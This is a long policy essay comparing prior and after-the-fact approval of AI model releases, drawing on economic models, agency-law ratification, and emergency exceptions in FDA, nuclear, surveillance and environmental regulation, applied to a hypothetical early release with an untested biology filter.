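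The best combination of approval, liability and withdrawal rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. When that benefit is small, liability is useful because it discourages the company from spending too much on testing products that aren't worth pursuing. When the benefit is large, liability can deter the company from developing a valuable product, so the regulator should drop liability and make approval and withdrawal more lenient. The paper's example is COVID-19 vaccines, where earlier approval made sense because the benefits to society were so large, and several governments agreed to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits.

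A company could make the same argument for releasing a model early if, say, hospitals urgently needed it to find a flaw in their software. The argument is weaker when the company is hurrying because a competitor has launched, since most of the benefit of an earlier release then goes to the company.

The model also assumes that evidence arrives as a continuous, noisy stream, so a regulator can watch a product getting worse and withdraw it in time. That describes frequent faults fairly well, such as a filter wrongly refusing customers' requests, but not a biological attack, where there may be almost no evidence of danger until the attack happens.

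### When people expect to be excused

These models mostly assume that the decision-maker will do what is best when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that choosing what is best at the time can lead to a worse outcome. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best choice. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the defences.

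A safety committee can end up in the same position. On 22 June, with customers relying on the model and no visible problems, approving the release may be the most sensible decision. But the product team could foresee this in April, when it was deciding whether to assign more people to the filter tests. If it expected the committee to excuse a late report, it had less reason to finish on time. Approvals that are each reasonable when given can therefore make the deadline ineffective.

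A company can also deliberately make a later refusal harder. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a company that can choose how hard its activity is to undo makes it harder than is best for society, because the regulator is then less likely to act. They give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating the two platforms, making a break-up harder. A product team could do something similar by signing long contracts or connecting a new model to the company's other services before the committee meets.

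Later review may also make a company behave better in the meantime, because it knows the regulator will look again. Ottaviani and Wickelgren call this the discipline effect and suggest it could explain why Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp to reduce misinformation. But the threat of reversal can stop a company from starting something worthwhile, so they find that in some cases a regulator should promise never to revisit an approval, or should compensate the company if it does.

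Promising to be strict later or lenient later can be useful, depending on what people would otherwise do. Strictness seems more important for an AI launch, because the team is usually eager to go ahead. An emergency authorisation provides some strictness because it lapses automatically. The committee can still give in and extend it, so it helps if someone outside the product team has to agree. Leniency would suit an engineer who must break a rule at night to stop an attack, and who might hesitate if managers were likely to punish a reasonable mistake.

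Control that comes only after release can also discourage companies from looking for dangers early. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If it has proof of harm, it can either ban the product or allow it with a fine. Without proof, it can investigate and may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

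One analysis finds that when fines, bans and investigations are set up so that the regulator makes the best decisions after release, the company has no reason to investigate before release. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves a product with unknown risks on the market, so discovering a harm would only lead to a fine for the company. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product with unknown risks. The company could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but the fine would take all its profit. To encourage early investigation, the rules have to make some later decisions worse, for example by allowing a ban without proof even when the expected harm is small.

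Figueroa and colleagues focus on products, such as asbestos, that are hard to modify once someone has found a problem. A hosted model is easier to fix, so their result may be too pessimistic for it. But the basic problem still applies if a safety committee lets a model stay in use unless someone proves it is dangerous, because the team then gains nothing by finishing its tests. The team would have a better reason to finish them if the model were taken down on a fixed date unless the results were in.

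Competition further weakens each company's incentive to look for harms, since a company that spends time looking may lose the market to a rival. Total investigation may still rise in the model, because several companies each do some. This is useful only if they share what they find, and in the model any harm a company discovers becomes public by assumption.

### A worked comparison

A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how the main factors combine. It compares the expected cost of a departure under prior review with the expected cost under later review.

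Under prior review, the company waits *d* days at a cost of *c* per day. The departure is harmful with probability *p*, and the review catches a harmful one with probability *q*. If the review misses it, the full harm is *H*. The expected cost is:

Prior review = *cd* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*

Under later review, the release goes ahead without a delay. The company both detects a harmful departure and reverses it with probability *s*, in which case the harm done before reversal is *h*. Otherwise the full harm *H* occurs. The expected cost is:

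Later review = *p*[*sh* + (1 − *s*)*H*]

Suppose each day of delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the review takes 7 days, the chance of harm is 2%, the review has an 80% chance of catching the harm beforehand, and the full harm is 1,000 units. The expected loss under prior review is then 7 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 11 units.

The cost of later review depends on what the reviewers can and will undo. If they reverse 81% of harmful departures and each reversal limits the harm to 50 units, later review costs 4.6 units, less than half as much as prior review. If they reverse only 27%, with everything else unchanged, it costs 14.9 units. If nothing can be undone, as with published model weights, *h* equals *H* and the cost is 20 units however diligent the reviewers are.

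An emergency authorisation combines prior approval with later review. Suppose a duty officer takes one day and catches half of the harmful departures, and the full committee reviews the rest after release. The cost is 1 unit for the delay plus half the cost of relying on later review alone.

| Situation | Prior review, 7 days | Later review only | One-day check, then later review |
|---|---|---|---|
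| Reviewers usually reverse (*s* = 0.81, *h* = 50) | 11 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Reviewers seldom reverse (*s* = 0.27, *h* = 50) | 11 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Nothing can be undone (*h* = *H*) | 11 | 20 | 11 |

With these numbers, later review is cheaper than a week of prior review only if the company reverses more than about 47% of harmful departures. A company that wants to rely on later review therefore needs to know how often its reviewers have reversed harmful departures in the past. Experiments on the timing of review give some evidence of how willing people are to do so.

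The results are sensitive to the other numbers too. With a delay of 21 days, as in the June example, the expected loss from prior review would be 25 units, more than the 20 units expected from an irreversible release with no effective review. Prior review would have the lower expected loss if the chance of harm were above about 2.6%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe that precisely, so a team that wants to launch could easily choose a number that supports its case.

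The calculation also leaves out several costs. Prior review sometimes blocks safe releases. If the committee wrongly refused 5% of them, and each was worth 100 units, the cost of prior review would rise by 4.9 units. Later reviewers can also wrongly withdraw a safe model, which may upset more people because customers are already using it.

The calculation treats the chance of harm as fixed, although Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that teams will ask for riskier exceptions if they expect to be excused. In the table's most favourable case for later review, later review loses its advantage over prior review if the chance of harm rises from 2% to 4.8%. The calculation probably also overstates the benefit of the combined approach, because it assumes that the committee is as good at finding problems the duty officer missed as it is at finding others, and the missed problems are likely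 to be harder to find.

Finally, frequent small losses and a very small chance of an enormous one can have the same average loss. A company might still reasonably insist on prior review when an enormous loss is possible, because it can recover from many small mistakes but perhaps not from one catastrophe.

### Ratification in agency law

The models assume that approval after the fact is possible, and agency law sets conditions for it. An agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or organisation, the principal. If an agent acts without authority, the principal can ratify the act, which generally gives it the same legal effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

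The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the usual US rules for ratification in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. The principal must then show that it accepts the act, expressly or through conduct. It must accept the whole transaction, not just the profitable parts. Ratification can come too late, for instance if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the other party to the deal.

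The most important condition for an AI company is knowledge of the material facts. A principal that ratifies without it isn't bound by its decision, unless it knew that its information was incomplete and went ahead anyway. Suppose that on 22 June the committee approves the June release after the product team tells it that the filter tests went well, when the filter failed a quarter of them. Under a similar rule in the company's policy, that approval wouldn't count. But if the committee knew that the team hadn't sent the results and approved the release without asking for them, it would have accepted the risk that they were bad.

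Conduct can ratify an act even if nobody makes a formal decision. A company that learns of an unauthorised contract and keeps the money from it may have ratified it. This makes sense in trade, where the other party needs to know whether it has a deal. It would be a poor rule for a safety policy, since a committee that never discussed an early release could be taken to have approved it because the company kept charging customers for it. A policy on exceptions should therefore require an express decision.

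The *Restatement* also protects a principal that is under pressure to ratify. Ratification usually frees the agent from liability to the principal, but not if the principal ratified to avoid a loss. A safety committee could likewise leave the model in use on 22 June because withdrawing it would disrupt hospitals, and still find that the manager was wrong to release it. Otherwise, every decision to avoid further disruption would also clear the person who caused the problem.

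Ratification has limits that a company can't remove. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a principal can ratify an act only if it could do the act itself both when the agent acts and at the time of ratification. A government lawyer had approved an appeal after the filing deadline, so his approval had no effect. By the same reasoning, a committee that had no power to grant exceptions in May shouldn't be able to approve a May exception in June. It also can't use ratification to take away other people's rights or excuse a breach of California's law, because the company can't waive either.

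Ratification mainly settles who is legally responsible for an act. It doesn't make a risky release safe or repair harm the release has already done.

### Breaking the rule openly

Oren Gross, a legal scholar, applied the idea of ratification to governments in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that in an extreme emergency, officials may have to break the law to do what they think is necessary to protect the public, but must openly admit what they did. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve it.

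The approval might be a law protecting the officials from liability, a prosecutor's decision not to charge them, or a jury's acquittal. But the public can also refuse, and the officials may then lose their jobs, pay damages or go to prison. They have to act before they know whether the public will approve.

Gross preferred this to stretching the law to cover the emergency. A court that reads a new power into the constitution during a crisis leaves that power available to later governments, which may use it in ordinary times. If officials admit that they broke the law, the rule stays as strict as before.

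The same reasoning counts against late amendments, such as Anthropic's in May 2025, and disputed interpretations, such as OpenAI's reading of its own framework. A company that needed to depart from its rule would instead have to admit the departure and ask for a judgement. However, Gross had grave public emergencies in mind, and a competitor's launch hardly qualifies as one.

One objection is that ratification would become routine. Frightened people tend to support their leaders, so officials could break the law with little fear of punishment, and after a few approvals they might stop regarding the law as a serious limit. Gross replies that officials can't be sure of approval, which makes them think harder before acting. They also have to defend their reasons in public, possibly after the fear has passed and more facts are known.

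This reply works only if the public might really refuse. If it has approved the last ten violations, an official can be fairly confident that it will approve the eleventh. Gross at least relies on a public that is separate from the officials it judges. A safety committee works for the same company as the product team and benefits from the same sales, so its approval is easier to predict. A company that wanted to use Gross's approach would need a more independent judge, and it would have to publish refusals as well as approvals so that people could see whether there was a real risk of refusal.

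The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects more broadly in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that governments shouldn't give up on controlling emergencies through law, because legislators and judges can design procedures that keep emergency decisions lawful. Several statutes allow emergency action on this basis, with approval afterwards. For an AI company, the equivalent is an exception clause that names who may act, on what grounds and for how long. That seems better than relying on open rule-breaking, because a company can foresee late tests and impatient customers, while a government can't foresee every crisis.

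Gross's condition of openness is still useful in cases the clause doesn't cover. Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India would not have met it, because people can't approve or reject a departure from policy that they don't know about.

### Approval regulation for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) draw directly on the economic work in *An FDA for AI?*, which examines whether governments should approve AI models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the product may go ahead. They cite Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani for the distinction between control before and after approval, and point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both kinds of control, since it can withdraw a drug it has approved.

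A regulator's power to refuse approval also improves testing, because a company will follow the regulator's instructions about tests more carefully if it can't sell the product otherwise. A drug company also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust, since much of its profit comes from new medicines, which will also need approval. An AI committee could create a similar incentive by reviewing a team's next model more strictly if the team misused an exception.

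However, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system currently suits frontier AI. Drug regulators know which product they are approving, can see that a company is testing it, and know many of the ways it might hurt people. But a small change to an AI model can alter its risks, and other companies can modify it after release. Some possible harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from large samples, as drug regulators can for liver damage.

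In the worked comparison, if poor tests cut the chance of catching a harmful release beforehand from 80% to 50%, the cost of prior review rises from 11 to 17 units. Later review then costs less, even if reversals are rare. Prior review still costs less when nothing can be undone, but by a smaller margin.

Later review can also fail because companies don't do the studies they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises, or 31%. An AI company that releases a model on the promise of later tests could easily fail to run them, because the team will have moved on to the next model and will have little to gain from results that might reveal problems.

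*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic about prior approval and proposes a detailed process for AI, modelled mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on the requirements the model had to meet before deployment and how to test them. The company would then have to pass those tests, and the regulator would set conditions for the model's use and for safety measures afterwards.

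Starting this early reduces the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. A regulator that first sees a model a week before launch will find it hard to refuse approval, because the company has already spent the money. If they agree on the tests during training, the company can't reasonably claim in the final week that it had no time to prepare. The report also lists unauthorised deployment, such as secret internal use, as one of the main difficulties.

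*Certified Safe* uses an American drug disaster from 1937 to argue for approval before release. A company checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover them, but more than 100 people had died by the time they collected what was left. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

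Doctors noticed the deaths within about a month, the inspectors could recover the unused bottles, and lawmakers could learn from the disaster and change the system. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour this kind of gradual learning, but they warn that it may fail for the most severe AI risks, because the first disaster could leave people in a situation that is hard to escape.

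## Rules on later approval in medicine, nuclear power, surveillance and environmental law

After the drug disaster of 1937, Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. Lawmakers have required prior approval for many other risky activities, and in each field someone has had a good reason to act before approval arrived. The exceptions lawmakers wrote for such cases are far more detailed than anything in the AI policies. Most specify who may act without prior approval, how soon that person must tell the authority, and what happens if the authority disagrees.

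### Treating a patient before the ethics board meets

In the United States, researchers normally need approval from an institutional review board to test a new drug or medical device on people. The board is a committee, often part of the hospital or university doing the research, that weighs the risks to patients against the likely benefits. But a doctor may have an experimental drug that might help a patient who will die before the board can meet.

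The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 56.104 Exemptions from IRB requirement* lets a doctor use an experimental treatment in an emergency without prior review by the institutional review board (IRB), if the doctor reports it to the board within five working days. Under the legal definition quoted by Michigan State University, an emergency means that the patient's life is in danger, no acceptable standard treatment is available, and there is too little time to get the board's approval.

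The exemption postpones only one of several checks. According to Columbia University's *Emergency Use*, the doctor still needs FDA authorisation before giving an experimental drug, though an official usually grants it by telephone and the written request can follow within 15 working days. The doctor must also determine that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease. The FDA's archived guidance, *Regulatory Information*, adds that the patient or a legal representative must still consent, unless the doctor and a second physician not taking part in the research both certify that a narrow exception applies.

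The board can't undo the treatment if it objects afterwards. Under the University of Utah's *SOP 506*, the board's chair or a designee checks each reported case against the FDA's conditions, and a case that fails goes to a full meeting. The board's letter about a reported case is expressly not an approval. The process is therefore a deviation report that someone other than the doctor has to check, unlike ratification in agency law, which treats an act as if it had been authorised from the start.

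Any later use of the same drug at the same institution needs the board's review. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that a hospital shouldn't turn away a second dying patient just because the board hasn't had time to meet, but the hospital is supposed to involve the board once it can foresee another case. The University of Utah also forbids researchers to report data from an emergency use as if it came from a planned study. A researcher therefore can't avoid review by running a trial as a series of emergencies.

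An AI company could use the same limit for its own emergencies. The first time a team had to act without the committee's approval, it could report the case within days. If the same problem might come up again, the committee would have to decide in advance how to handle it.

### Changing a study to remove a hazard

Researchers also need a review board's approval to change a study already under way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 56.108 IRB functions and operations* makes an exception for changes "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards" to the people taking part. If patients in a trial start fainting at the planned dose, the researchers can lower it immediately, without waiting for the board.

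The federal rule requires prompt reporting but gives no number of days. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's guidance on changes made to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects sets deadlines of five business days for studies of experimental devices and fourteen for all others. Researchers there must submit both an "unanticipated problem" report, which explains what happened and why they couldn't wait, and a "change of protocol", which covers the plan for the study. Whether the researchers were right to act is therefore handled separately from what the rule should be from now on. Anthropic dealt with both questions at once in October 2024, when it disclosed its late tests in the same announcement that doubled the interval between tests.

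The board can suspend or end a study that isn't following its requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm. It must give its reasons and promptly report the suspension to the researcher, the institution and the FDA. The institution's own officials can stop research that the board has approved but can't approve research that the board hasn't approved. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the CEO can go ahead with a release after the Safety Advisory Group has recommended against it.

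The board's chair or an experienced member can approve minor changes and research with minimal risk alone, but only a full meeting can reject them. This protects researchers from a hasty refusal by one colleague, and it limits approval by one person to cases where a mistake would do little damage. By this standard, a duty officer could approve a small model update alone, but would have to send the June release, with its untested biology filter, to the full committee.

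### Changes to how a company makes a drug

Drug companies often change how they make a medicine after the FDA has approved it, for example by replacing a machine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts these changes by how likely they are to make the medicine less safe or less effective. (An NDA is a new drug application.)

If a change has "substantial potential" for harm, such as a new ingredient or a different way of sterilising the drug, the company must wait for the FDA's approval before it sells the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company must notify the FDA at least 30 days before it starts selling, but it can then start even if the FDA hasn't made a decision. Changes with minimal potential for harm, such as a new code stamped on a tablet, only have to appear in the company's next annual report.

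A company can make some changes, such as strengthening a warning on the label or adding a quality test, as soon as the FDA receives notice of them, because waiting for approval would leave patients less protected. A similar rule for AI would let a developer tighten its biology filter immediately but require approval before loosening it.

The company first decides which category a change belongs in. If it classifies the change as moderate, the FDA can tell it during the 30 days that the change is major and needs approval, or that information is missing, and the company must then hold the product back. The AI policies have no equivalent, so a developer that classifies an update as minor, or a trial with forty customers as internal, usually has nobody outside the company to correct it.

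Even for the smallest changes, the company must assess the effects before it sells the product, although the annual report can come later. The EU's Code of Practice similarly allows a signatory to deliver the full report on a model late, but not to postpone the judgement about its risks.

If the FDA disapproves a change after the company has started selling the changed product, it can order the company to stop distributing it. By then, some patients may already have taken the product, which is presumably why the FDA requires prior approval for changes with a high potential for harm.

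A company can also arrange a quicker route in advance by submitting a protocol that describes the tests it would run for a certain type of change and the results it would need. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may go into a lower category. This gives the company a reason to agree on the tests early, and it lets the FDA review the standard before anyone is in a hurry to meet it.

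The FDA wrote these rules to carry out a section of the federal drug law, and published guidance to help companies decide how to report each change (FDA, 2004). Companies therefore don't rely only on their own judgment to categorise changes. But the categories depend on experience with sterilisation, packaging and chemical impurities, and AI developers don't yet have comparable experience with their models.

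### Nuclear plants in an emergency

A nuclear power plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how to run the reactor. For example, they may allow a plant to operate for only a few days with a backup pump out of service. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an emergency exception in 1982, its regulations did not permit departures from these limits "under any circumstances". An operator who saw that following the licence would endanger the public could not lawfully depart from it.

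Under section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and the operators must see no immediate way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. The NRC explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is the lowest rank that can approve a departure.

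The plant doesn't need the NRC's permission before or after the departure, but it must notify the NRC within an hour. The NRC can then investigate whether the conditions for an emergency applied. The rule combines prior approval inside the plant with a fast report to an outside regulator, so staff can respond to an emergency without first reaching a government official, and the NRC learns of the departure while it may still be going on.

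An AI company might need this kind of exception when someone is attacking a model already in use. If its policy requires two managers to approve any change to a live filter, an engineer who notices the attack at 3 a.m. should be able to tighten the filter if one senior colleague agrees. A product team's request to release a model on 1 June wouldn't qualify, because waiting three weeks for the committee would put nobody in danger.

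The Code of Federal Regulations has a separate exception that lets a plant depart from its licence to meet national security objectives during a national security emergency. Congress or the President, not the plant, must have established the emergency, and the "national command authority", meaning the President and the Secretary of Defense, must designate the objectives through the NRC. This is a sensible precaution, because "national security" could otherwise cover almost anything. Some AI developers might be tempted to justify an early release by the need to stay ahead of China, and a rule like this would prevent them from making that judgement on their own.

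The NRC kept the emergency rule when it wrote new regulations for advanced reactors. Section 53.740 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the same conditions for the action, but for some plants it also allows another class of licensed operator to approve the departure.

### Permission to keep a reactor running

Sometimes a nuclear plant is about to break its licence when there is no emergency. For example, if a pump has been out of service for nearly as long as the licence allows and the repair will take another day, the plant has to shut down the reactor. But according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), reactors are safest when they are either fully shut down or running at power, and moving between the two can increase the risk.

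In such a case, the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which is a promise not to enforce a licence condition for a short period. The plant must show that it couldn't reasonably have avoided the problem and that there isn't time to amend the licence. It must also take compensatory measures, such as posting people to watch for fires or stopping other maintenance, so that the extra time causes no net increase in risk. The licence doesn't change, and the plant must still report what happened.

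To estimate the extra risk, the NRC takes the yearly rate of core damage expected with the equipment out of service, subtracts the normal rate, and multiplies the difference by the length of the exception. With invented figures, suppose the normal rate is 1 in 100,000 per year and the missing pump raises it to 5 in 100,000. Running for three more days then adds a probability of about 1 in 3 million (4/100,000 × 3/365), and running for ten days adds more than three times as much. Because the added risk grows the longer the plant runs with the fault, there is good reason to put an end date on every exception.

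No AI developer can do this calculation for a biological attack, because nobody has a reliable figure for either the normal rate or the increase. A safety committee could still ask the underlying questions: how much would a shutdown or delay reduce safety, how could the team compensate for the missing protection, and how long would the exception last? The comparison with a shutdown also applies only to a model already in use, and the company in the example has nothing to shut down on 1 June because it hasn't launched its model yet.

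This is a form of prior approval, though a quick one. If the NRC refuses, the plant must do what its licence requires, as the NRC explained in older guidance. The same guidance calls for careful scrutiny of requests that result from poor planning or that repeat an earlier request for the same reason. The NRC has also told its staff that it expects them to issue these notices infrequently and that they have no obligation to issue one at all. In the current manual, it warns plants that it is "not appropriate to just plan on requesting a NOED once something breaks". ("NOED" is the NRC's abbreviation for such a notice.)

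Even after the NRC has issued a notice, it can penalise the plant for violations that caused the problem. For example, it may let a plant that neglected its pump keep running because a shutdown would be more dangerous, and still penalise the plant for the neglect. The *Restatement* has a similar rule for agents whose principal ratifies only to avoid a loss.

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules. The first major change to be completed covers the use of test data from government-backed reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency published a 553-page proposal in July 2026 and hoped to consider a final version around the end of the year. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that exemptions are "inefficient" and "not predictable", and he wants new kinds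 of reactor to have rules that fit them. His complaint is about new designs that need exemptions to get a licence, not about faults such as a broken pump. It would also apply to an AI policy that required a test that no longer suited new models, since the company would have to approve the same exception for every release.

### Surveillance before a court order

US surveillance law has the closest match to an emergency authorisation, as defined in the June example. The government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before it can monitor the communications of a suspected spy in the United States. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

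Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1805. Issuance of order*, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance without a court order if an emergency leaves no time to get one. The Attorney General must reasonably determine that the facts would justify an order, and must inform a judge when authorising the surveillance. The government must then apply to the court for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days.

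Without a court order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or seven days after the Attorney General authorised it, whichever comes first. A late application or a slow court therefore doesn't extend the seven-day limit.

A refusal also limits how the government can use the information it has already collected. It can't use any of it as evidence, or otherwise disclose it, in a trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Officials can't use information about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. These limits apply whenever surveillance ends without an order, even if the government never applied for one.

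The ban on use is meant to remove the benefit of acting without approval. It isn't complete, because information about foreigners could still be useful to an intelligence agency outside official proceedings. It also doesn't restore people's privacy. But it makes officials consider, before they start, whether the judge will agree, since their effort may be wasted if the judge refuses.

A developer could copy this by denying a team the benefits of an early release if the committee later refuses it. The team might have to delete the user data it collected, or be unable to count the sales towards its bonuses. For internal deployment, the company could forbid using the model's output to train a successor. It would then need to keep careful records of where the output goes from the first day, so that it could remove the output later.

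The law provides an even shorter permission for when a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad enters the United States. The head of the agency can let the monitoring continue for up to 72 hours if a gap would threaten someone's life or safety, but must promptly notify the Attorney General and request an emergency authorisation. More independent decision-makers can therefore grant longer permissions. The agency head can allow three days, the Attorney General seven, and a judge 90 days or, for some foreign targets, up to a year.

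The original 1978 act, in the Statutes at Large, required surveillance to end after 24 hours unless a judge had approved it. Congress later extended this deadline to 72 hours and then, in 2008, to seven days. A longer deadline gives the government time to write a more careful application, which can help the judge make a better decision, but it also lets surveillance continue for longer without a judge's approval. A company that sets a deadline for its safety committee will face the same tradeoff, and will probably get requests to extend the deadline.

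It is hard to tell how much of a check the court provides. Aftergood (2013), in *FISA Surveillance Applications Rose Slightly in 2012*, reported that the government made 1,856 applications for surveillance or physical searches in 2012, and that the court denied no requests for electronic surveillance. If the Attorney General can count on approval, the risk of losing the information does little to discourage weak requests.

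FISC replied to this in its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013), saying that the government normally submits a proposed application a week in advance and the court's lawyers then telephone with questions and concerns. The court counted substantive changes in about a quarter of the matters it received over three months in 2013. The government can also drop an application that the lawyers criticise, so one that would have failed may never be formally refused. This is a fair point, but outsiders can't check whether the changes were important. A company that publishes how often its committee refuses exceptions should also publish how often the committee attaches conditions and how often teams withdraw requests.

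### Projects built without an environmental assessment

The exceptions in medicine and nuclear power are mostly for people who need to prevent harm quickly. In environmental law, builders have often asked for later approval only because they started building without it, and courts have been more suspicious of these requests.

European Union law requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before they give consent. Ireland allowed developers to build first and then apply for "retention permission", which had the same effect as ordinary planning permission. In *Commission v Ireland* (2008), the EU Court of Justice held that this broke EU law. Developers could get retention permission without showing any exceptional circumstances, so they had little reason to check beforehand whether their project needed an assessment. The court also thought authorities should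 prevent environmental damage at the source, which they cannot do if they assess a project after the damage is done.

The judgment is usually called Derrybrien, after the wind farm in County Galway that its other half concerned. The wind farm had planning permission before construction began, but nobody had properly assessed the effects of digging up the peat and building roads across it. In October 2003, during construction, a huge mass of peat slid down the hillside, polluted a river and killed tens of thousands of fish. The case therefore shows two different failures, approving too late and approving without a proper assessment. A safety committee could make the second mistake by approving a release in advance without looking at the biology filter.

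The court allows countries to approve an unlawful project after the fact in certain cases, but this must remain an exception and must not give developers a way around the rules. In the *Comune di Corridonia* judgment of 2017, about biogas plants in Italy, the court added that a late assessment must cover the harm a plant has already done as well as its future effects. If a safety committee reviewed a release in late June, it would similarly have to look at what users had done with the model since 1 June, as well as whether it was safe to leave online.

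Ireland changed its system in 2010 but still didn't carry out a proper assessment of Derrybrien. In 2019, the court ordered it to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 for every day until it complied. Ireland's planning board refused the wind farm permission in 2022, and the owner decided to shut it down. The refusal came almost fourteen years after the court's original judgment, and the wind farm had been producing electricity for most of that time.

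### India's Supreme Court changes its mind

India has required prior environmental clearance for many projects since 1994. In 2017, the government gave projects that had started without it six months to apply for clearance, and in 2021 it issued a standing procedure for such cases. Under that procedure, a company already operating without clearance could pay a penalty of 1% of the project's cost, plus 0.25% of its turnover during the violation.

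In *Vanashakti v. Union of India*, decided on 16 May 2025, two Supreme Court judges struck down both measures and barred the government from granting retrospective clearances in any form, but left existing clearances in place. On 18 November 2025, in *Confederation of Real Estate Developers of India v. Vanashakti*, a three-judge bench recalled that ruling by two votes to one and sent the original case back for a new hearing. The November ruling therefore reopened the question but did not establish that retrospective clearance is always lawful.

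The majority was most concerned about finished buildings. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai said that public projects worth about 200 billion rupees, including a hospital and an airport, might have to be demolished. If the law would have allowed a project on that site, the owner could demolish it, apply for clearance and rebuild it, which would cause more pollution than leaving it standing. The majority also thought the May ruling treated people unequally, because it protected those who already had a retrospective clearance but refused everyone still waiting for one. The majority held that the two judges had not properly considered earlier decisions that allowed such clearances in exceptional cases.

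In dissent, Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, one of the two judges who had decided the case in May, argued that the law required *prior* clearance and did not allow retrospective clearance. He thought the decisions that the majority relied on had themselves overlooked older rulings against such clearances. He also distinguished the precautionary principle, which requires people to prevent environmental damage before it happens, from the polluter-pays principle, which only deals with compensation afterwards. A fine therefore can't replace an assessment that might have prevented the damage.

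The majority has the better argument about a hospital that already exists, because demolishing it would punish patients who had nothing to do with the violation and waste the money and materials used to build it. But the dissent is more persuasive about the next builder, who now knows that a finished project is hard to refuse. Kydland and Prescott described the same problem with houses on a flood plain. The low penalty makes it worse, because a company might willingly pay 1% of its costs to avoid a delay of several months.

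A larger penalty could let the hospital stay open while leaving the builder worse off than if the builder had applied on time. Similarly, if a safety committee can only punish a team by withdrawing the model, it will often leave the model in use and the team unpunished.

### Which emergencies count

The rules differ in many details, as the table shows, but the purpose of each exception is a good guide to how lenient it is.

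| Exception | Who may use it | Deadline | If the authority objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental treatment without ethics review | The doctor, with the FDA's prior authorisation for drugs | Report to the board within 5 working days | Nobody can undo the treatment; further use needs the board's review |
| Change to a study to remove a hazard | The researchers | Prompt report to the board | The board can require changes or suspend the study |
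| Moderate change to how a company makes a drug | The manufacturer | Notice 30 days before sale, or on the day for some changes | The FDA can order the company to stop distribution |
| Departure from a nuclear licence in an emergency | Plant staff, with a senior operator's prior approval | Report to the NRC within an hour | The NRC can investigate and impose penalties |
| Notice of enforcement discretion | The NRC, at the plant's request | Before the plant breaks the licence condition | The plant must do what the licence requires |
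| Emergency surveillance | The Attorney General | Application to a judge within 7 days | The surveillance stops, with strict limits on use of the information |
| Late approval of a project in the EU | National authorities, in exceptional cases | No general EU deadline | The owner may have to close or remove the project |

Doctors, researchers and nuclear operators can act before an outside authority decides because a delay could hurt or kill someone. The exception in surveillance law is somewhat broader, since it covers urgent intelligence that may not involve an immediate threat to life. None of these four exceptions covers a company that would lose money by waiting. When builders have wanted later approval to avoid financial losses, the EU court has insisted that such approval remain exceptional, and India's judges have disagreed about whether to allow it at all.

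Most requests to release an AI model early would fall into the last group. A competitor's launch or an advertising campaign is a business reason, and it does little to justify releasing first and seeking approval later. Some requests are true emergencies, such as an update that fixes a dangerous flaw in a model people are already using. A company could allow later approval for those and still require prior approval for ordinary launches, even when the timing is inconvenient.

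### Whether a company can copy these rules

All of these regimes rely on an authority outside the organisation that wants to act, and that authority can punish or stop it. The NRC can fine a plant or shut it down, and a judge can end surveillance. A developer's safety committee usually consists of the requesters' colleagues, and its power depends on a policy the company can amend. If the company copied the seven-day limit from surveillance law but let the CEO extend it, the limit would protect much less than it does in the statute.

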